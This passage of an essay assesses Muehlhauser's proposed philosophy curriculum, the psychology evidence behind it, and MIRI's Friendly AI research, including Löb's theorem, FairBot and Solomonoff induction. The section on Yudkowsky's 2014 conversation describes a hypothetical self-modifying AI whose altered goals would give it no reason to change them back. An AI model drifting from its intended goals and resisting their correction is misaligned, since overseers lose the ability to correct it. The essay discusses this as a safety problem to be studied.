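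Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher, was not persuaded. He and every other philosopher he knew who had studied Solomonoff induction thought less of it afterward. He also thought that LessWrong's users often misunderstood what their opponents in decision theory were trying to do. Philosophers might ignore a technical idea because they can't follow it or because they understand it and find it disappointing, and the citation counts are consistent with both explanations.

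Bensinger's comparison resembles a rough trial of Muehlhauser's curriculum, since many people on LessWrong had learned Bayesian reasoning and cognitive science before any philosophy. However, he scored the two groups by whether they reached answers he considered correct. One commenter who agreed with his answers found this "profoundly underwhelming" as an explanation, because it amounted to saying that LessWrong had better intuitions.

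### Do philosophers reason better than other people?

In the post before this one, Muehlhauser used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten. MIT students averaged 2.18 correct answers and people at a LessWrong meetup averaged 2.69. Philosophers did noticeably worse than both groups.

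MIT selects students partly for the kind of reasoning the test measures, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of philosophy courses. Livengood and colleagues had made a fairer comparison in 2010, finding that among more than 4,000 people, philosophers did better on the test than others with the same level of education. But this doesn't show that studying philosophy improved their scores, because reflective people may be more likely to study it.

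Muehlhauser had stronger evidence in a 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. They gave moral puzzles to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. In some puzzles, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one person or, in another version, by pushing somebody into its path. People who read the pushing version first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

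Order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It even changed whether they later endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine that harm done as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order themselves, so we can be confident that it caused the difference. We can't tell how the same people would have answered without their philosophical training, but the training clearly hadn't made them immune to order effects.

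They published a second experiment in 2015 that is a bigger problem for Muehlhauser. This time they included a version of a famous problem by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme when they read that "200 will be saved", and most prefer the gamble when they read that "400 will die", though the two descriptions are equivalent. The philosophers were as inconsistent as other academics. Those who said they already knew about this kind of framing effect, or claimed expertise in the subject, did no better, and making people stop and think didn't help.

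So philosophers do make the errors Muehlhauser worried about, and having heard of the errors doesn't protect them. This counts against a curriculum that teaches psychology mostly through textbooks, although Muehlhauser himself had doubted that reading about biases was enough.

### Kahneman's own mistake

Some of the psychology was also wrong. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has a chapter on priming, the idea that a word or picture can influence people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, students who had worked with words connected with old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman told his readers they had to believe such results.

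In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and timed them with infrared sensors. They found slowing only when they had led the people running the sessions to expect it. That September, about ten weeks before Muehlhauser's post, Kahneman wrote to priming researchers warning of a "train wreck" and urging them to check one another's results systematically. Later attempts to repeat other priming experiments also failed, including some in which reminders of money had supposedly made people more selfish.

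In 2017, after critics showed how weak the statistics behind the chapter were, Kahneman responded on their blog that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect an effect reliably. He also saw the irony that his first paper with Tversky, in 1971, had been about researchers who trust small samples too much. Kahneman made this error forty years after he helped discover it, so a student who has read about it in a handbook will probably make it too.

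Kahneman's book also presents ego depletion, the theory that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on about 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

The older research on judgement has replicated much better. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, was stronger than in the original studies. The disease problem also replicated, with an effect about half the original size. Two priming experiments in the same project did not. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study of how people choose between gambles, with about 4,000 people in 19 countries, and found broadly the same pattern.

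One LessWrong commenter anticipated some of this. When others discussed brain scans of people listening to Bach, the commenter reminded them of an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead fish. The scans appeared to show brain activity because the researchers had deliberately skipped the usual correction for running thousands of statistical tests at once. Muehlhauser wanted philosophy students to read more neuroscience, including the neuroscience of art, so they would need to know about this kind of error.

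I don't think the failures justify a return to armchair philosophy, because psychologists found them with larger samples and better statistics, and Muehlhauser's students would at least be learning probability. But a course that starts with the latest science will sometimes teach claims that turn out to be false, and students who haven't learned how to judge an experiment can't tell which ones.

### Teaching people to reason

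One critic thought the post itself was evidence against the proposed training, because Muehlhauser had the recommended background and still argued badly. This is a fair complaint about the four abstracts, but one person's work isn't enough evidence to judge a curriculum.

Some parts of the training work. In the 1980s Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett telephoned men taking an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and others at the end, and pretended to be running a survey about sport. They asked why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A good answer is that an outstanding first season is partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat. The proportion giving such a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end, though nobody had told the students that the call was about statistics. Selection is an unlikely explanation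 because both groups had chosen the same course.

Nisbett and two other colleagues then followed graduate students over two years. Psychology students improved by about 70% on questions about statistics and research methods, including questions about everyday situations, while chemistry students hardly improved. The students had chosen their own subjects, but the researchers compared each group with its own earlier scores.

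Training against specific biases also has some effect. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play an educational computer game or watch a video about errors such as anchoring and looking only for confirming evidence. The game reduced the errors by about 32% immediately and 24% at least two months later, while the video reduced them by about 19% both times. Because assignment was random, self-selection can't explain these results, but the later tests covered the same biases as the training.

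Forecasting is a harder test because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In forecasting tournaments on international politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to less than an hour of training in probability and common biases were 6–11% more accurate over the following year than people without it. The advantage appeared in each of four years.

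None of these people were doing philosophy. The Center for Applied Rationality, which Muehlhauser hoped would help produce better philosophers, surveyed people before its workshops and about a year afterwards, but it had no control group and asked mostly about habits and well-being.

The best result for philosophy teaching came from a different method, in which students draw diagrams of the arguments in philosophical texts. Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week Princeton seminar that used this method and gave students feedback every week. On logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, the seminar students improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than a comparison group, which is a lot for one course. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also preferred their essays. The researchers didn't assign students at random, so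 part of the gain may be due to keener students choosing the seminar. The texts were extracts from contemporary analytic philosophy, which Muehlhauser wanted to leave until students had finished everything else.

Ordinary philosophy degrees may improve reasoning too. Philosophy students have done very well on graduate admission tests since at least the 1980s, particularly in verbal reasoning. On the math section of the general graduate test, they do better than most humanities students but worse than physics and engineering students. So Russell's remark about exact minds is partly true if "exact" means mathematical.

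These scores could be entirely due to selection. In 2025, Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez tested this possibility using records of more than half a million US undergraduates, comparing philosophy majors with students in other subjects who had started college at a similar level. Philosophy majors finished ahead of students in every other major on tests of verbal and logical reasoning. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about habits such as looking for evidence and considering other views.

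Adjusting for where students started removes much but not all of the selection problem. Students who choose philosophy might have improved faster in any subject, only some graduates take the admission tests, and people aren't reliable judges of their own open-mindedness. This is still the best evidence available on what a philosophy degree does. Most of those degrees would have included plenty of the old texts, so the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard philosophical education damages students' thinking.

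No published study has compared Muehlhauser's curriculum with the usual one. A department could run a small trial by randomly assigning first-year students to start with either probability and the psychology of judgement or Plato and Descartes. Both groups would then take the same philosophy course, and outsiders would mark their essays without knowing who had taken what. The markers would have to agree on what good philosophy is, which Muehlhauser and many of his critics disagreed about.

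## Why did MIRI want philosophy of this kind?

MIRI wanted the first AI that surpassed human beings to be a Friendly one, and its researchers thought this depended on questions philosophers hadn't answered. The most obvious question was what such an AI should value. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and LessWrong contributor who often worked on MIRI's problems from outside it, argued in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) that an AI meant to make the best use of the whole universe would need a complete moral philosophy. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a way around some of the difficulty. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that. In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser asked whether this was a coherent idea, given how confused human values are.

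MIRI also lacked a full theory of how the AI should reason. Standard probability theory covers uncertainty about the world, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no machine does. An AI may have to bet on whether a program will crash, or whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, before it has time to work out the answer.

Yudkowsky thought it would be harder still to design an AI that could rewrite its own code without changing its goals. He explained why in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It records a discussion between MIRI and three sceptics: Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that it is riskier for an AI to edit its own code than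 to learn a new fact, because one bad edit could permanently warp the whole system. An AI with altered goals would judge further edits by those goals, so it would have no reason to change them back.

He didn't think testing could rule this out. If someone made 1,000 draws from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw. But a superintelligent AI in the real world can do things that no earlier version could, so it is not a draw from the same barrel as the earlier tests.

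Steinhardt doubted that one faulty part could do so much damage. He pointed out that the brain makes almost no decisions in a single place, and he thought that an AI that blindly adopted whatever had worked before would simply work badly. Yudkowsky answered that brains are also just what worked before, and that they break all the time. Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers can't risk a failure. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover has so little to deal with in space, where "there's not that much stuff".

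Amodei asked whether a vision system that learned statistically, as neural networks do, would be enough to make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one, as long as it only supplied beliefs and didn't choose actions or rewrite the AI. So MIRI's demand for rigour was narrower than it may sound.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called work of this kind "philosophy with a deadline". Philosophers can usually leave a question open for another century, but MIRI expected somebody to build a self-improving AI whether or not these questions had been answered. After that, it might be too late to correct a wrong answer.

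### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (November 2013), Muehlhauser described how to meet the deadline. Philosophers make a vague question more precise until someone can state it as mathematics. Once mathematicians have solved it, engineers can build something that uses the solution.

His model case was causal inference. Philosophers had long disputed whether anyone could learn what causes what without experiments. In the 1990s Pearl and others showed that observations alone sometimes reveal the direction of causation.

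Suppose that burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but on a night when the alarm rang, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. If the alarm were instead a common cause of the other two, or a link in a chain between them, they would be related overall but unrelated when we looked only at nights when the alarm rang. Provided there are no hidden causes or freak coincidences, we can therefore infer from the data that burglaries and earthquakes both cause the alarm to ring. Software can now search for such patterns in seconds.

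In *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality*, Dong traces a crucial step to philosophers of science at Carnegie Mellon, who represented an intervention as a change to the diagram. If doctors assign treatments by lottery, for example, the arrow from the size of a patient's kidney stones to the treatment disappears. This supports Muehlhauser's choice of Carnegie Mellon as a model, but also means that his best example of philosophy becoming mathematics happened partly in a philosophy department.

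This essay helps explain the 2012 curriculum. A student needs logic, probability and the theory of computation to turn a question into mathematics. Psychology matters earlier, while the question is still vague and researchers can't yet use a proof to find their mistakes. This outlook can fairly be called "naturalized" in Quine's sense, though Muehlhauser didn't use the word as a slogan in the post. He also had a practical reason to prefer technical problems, since they attracted very able people more easily than questions of strategy did.

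Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose class Muehlhauser had considered too demanding for most philosophy students, had a similar method of looking for pieces of a big question that science can address. Alan Turing had done this when he replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Muehlhauser interviewed Aaronson about philosophical progress in 2013 and asked what a mathematically able student should study to make such progress.

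In the interview, Aaronson called the obsession with reinterpreting the old masters by far the most important disease of philosophy. A reader of his blog replied that only about 5% of the papers in the *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of the best articles, were about an old master. Muehlhauser answered that the *Annual*'s judges were unusually keen on formal philosophy and that the top journals still published a fair number of papers on old masters. In *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress*, Aaronson admitted that the philosophy he had seen might be unrepresentative.

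Aaronson's own examples fit poorly with Muehlhauser's proposed curriculum. He said that Gödel spent vast amounts of time on Leibniz, that Turing was studying Descartes around the time he wrote his paper on machine intelligence, and that Einstein loved Spinoza. Old books may have had little to do with what these men discovered, but all three did the kind of work Muehlhauser wanted from philosophers after reading philosophers he wanted students to read less.

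### Programs that cooperate

Muehlhauser's most successful example from Friendly AI started with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran in 1983. Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice applying to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators would each earn $3 from their pairing, and two defectors would each earn $1. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing.

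Defecting pays more whatever the other person does. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

Hofstadter thought they should have cooperated. He argued that equally rational people with the same problem will reach the same answer, so the real choice is between everybody cooperating and everybody defecting. He called this superrationality. The idea is appealing but vague, because it leaves unclear how a player could know that the others reason the same way.

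Moshe Tennenholtz made it more precise by replacing the people with computer programs that can read each other's code. A program might cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defect. Two copies would cooperate, but an extra space in one of them would make both defect.

Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops found something sturdier. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and if not it defects. When two FairBots meet, it seems that each must wait for the other, so that neither finds a proof and both defect. In fact they cooperate, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem applies to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving things about arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove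 S. The argument goes like this:

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that S is provable.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each will therefore cooperate, because that is its rule, and so S is true.
4. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
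6. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't need to have the same code. An opponent can't cheat FairBot either, because as long as the formal system proves only truths, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return. But it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could earn more by defecting. The researchers designed another program, PrudentBot, which takes advantage of such opponents but still cooperates with FairBot. They also found a way to calculate how any two programs of this type will treat each other, which engineers could use.

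Muehlhauser was right to say only that superrationality "seems", for the most part, to have become mathematics. FairBot needs to read its opponent's code and may need an enormous amount of time to find a proof. Hofstadter's friends couldn't read one another's minds, and he thought they should cooperate simply because they were alike. The theorem doesn't show whether he was right.

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an AI that modifies itself. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor will take any action that it can prove safe. The AI must then prove that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both use the same formal system, the AI must prove within that system that whatever the system can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that allows this can prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI could safely trust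 a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and found some partial solutions. Muehlhauser called it a toy version of one part of the self-modification problem.

### What Solomonoff induction leaves out

In Muehlhauser's view, people are fairly good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something on the way. His example was Solomonoff induction, with its preference for short programs. It gives a sequence of observations x the weight

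M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. As new observations come in, the method drops every program that got them wrong. If some program really does generate the observations, the predictions eventually become almost perfect.

This is not a complete answer to the old question of how to learn from experience, though it looks like one, and Muehlhauser noted that some very sophisticated thinkers had taken it for one. No computer can carry out the sum exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce the required output. And because every hypothesis is a program, if the world contained something that no program could reproduce, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could never come to believe in it.

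The model also leaves the reasoner out of the world it reasons about. An AI designed this way could predict that an anvil will fall on a certain computer without being able to recognize that it is that computer. Dai had posted a list of open problems with Solomonoff induction in June 2012, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Given these problems, the philosophers who studied the method and were disappointed by it seem less foolish.

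### Whether MIRI needed philosophers

Dai had a more basic doubt about reforming philosophy. A week before Muehlhauser published his curriculum, Dai predicted that philosophers who became more rational would mostly become more uncertain, which wouldn't help anyone build a Friendly AI. He also thought outsiders had made most of the interesting recent advances in philosophy, such as Turing's work on computation and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's on decision theory. He attributed this to background knowledge and raw ability.

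Another commenter answered with a long list of work by professionals, including Quine, Kripke and Rawls. Dai knew about a third of it and found that third less useful. Somebody else mentioned the Carnegie Mellon group and predicted that people would say its work wasn't really philosophy. That is a problem for Dai's comparison because, as a reader of his *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) pointed out, people tend to stop calling a problem philosophy once someone has solved it.

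In that post, Dai asked why anyone should expect a Friendly AI team to get many different philosophical problems right. A team with an 80% chance of solving each of ten unrelated problems would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. Better training might raise the 80%, but it would have to raise it a lot.

Critics also asked why MIRI spent so little time on ethics. One reply on LessWrong was that few people at MIRI thought the main difficulty was writing a good enough list of moral principles, and that MIRI's staff worried more about making an AI keep any goal at all while it rewrote itself. This is a fair reason to start elsewhere, but the moral questions remain. Even under coherent extrapolated volition, someone has to decide whose wishes count and what it means to think more clearly.

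MIRI's distance from the profession probably hurt it. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, believed in 2017 that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory. He based this mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously. Few others had taken it up, which Dewey blamed on poor communication and social barriers. MIRI did eventually work with a professional philosopher, Ben Levinstein, who had defended his colleagues against Bensinger. He and Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor at MIRI, wrote a paper on decision theory that the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020.

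### Did the mathematics apply to real AI?

Dewey was much less impressed by MIRI's formal research as a way to make AI safe. He gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful, even if it reached maturity. He couldn't find a case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. Engineers had hardly used even Solomonoff induction, the obvious candidate. Most AI researchers outside MIRI were not enthusiastic about the research, including some who took the dangers of AI seriously. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted some of the formal work to continue, because hardly anyone else would do it and MIRI might be right.

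The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explained MIRI's choice. MIRI's researchers expected these problems to matter whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred, and they avoided subjects that many others were studying. Soares told Dewey that Turing, Bayes and Pearl were better examples of useful theory than Solomonoff. He compared early mistakes in AI design to a decision in the 1970s about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

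Dewey was right about the kind of AI people would build. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from huge amounts of human writing and from feedback, and nobody derived them from a theory of ideal reasoning. This wouldn't have surprised MIRI much. In the 2014 transcript, Muehlhauser said that the quickest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other methods. Yudkowsky had little hope of making such a project safe by handing it a set of theorems. They were counting on a more careful project that would design for safety from the start, and no such project has produced a leading system.

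Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and later worked at Open Philanthropy. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, to postpone what Bostrom calls the deadline.

### Philosophy in AI today

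In 2019 Dai published a list called *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. ("Alignment" is now the usual name for making AI systems do what people intend.) Six years later, he reported that a few philosophers had called the list helpful but that he knew of no concrete results. He could name only one professional philosopher working directly on alignment, Amanda Askell of Anthropic.

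Askell is the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude. This long document describes in ordinary English how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. It relies mostly on Claude's good judgement, has few fixed rules, and doesn't adopt any theory of what goodness is. The constitution applies philosophy to engineering without first turning it into mathematics, and it is closer to Aristotle's ethics than to anything on Muehlhauser's reading list. Other philosophers are interested in the same questions. Will MacAskill, for instance, discussed with Robert Wiblin whether an AI should encourage people to be better or simply do as they ask.

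AI systems might also do the philosophy themselves. Dai argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that unsolved philosophical problems make a good future with AI harder to reach. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that a computer can check a proof or test a program while an AI is being trained, but there is no similar test for a theory of justice. Muehlhauser had made the same point about human philosophers.

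Some people who have debated this with Dai are more hopeful. They expect obedient AI assistants with no philosophical ambitions of their own, which would set out every position on a question and the most serious objections to each. That would save philosophers a lot of work, though someone would still have to notice if the assistant left out the right answer.
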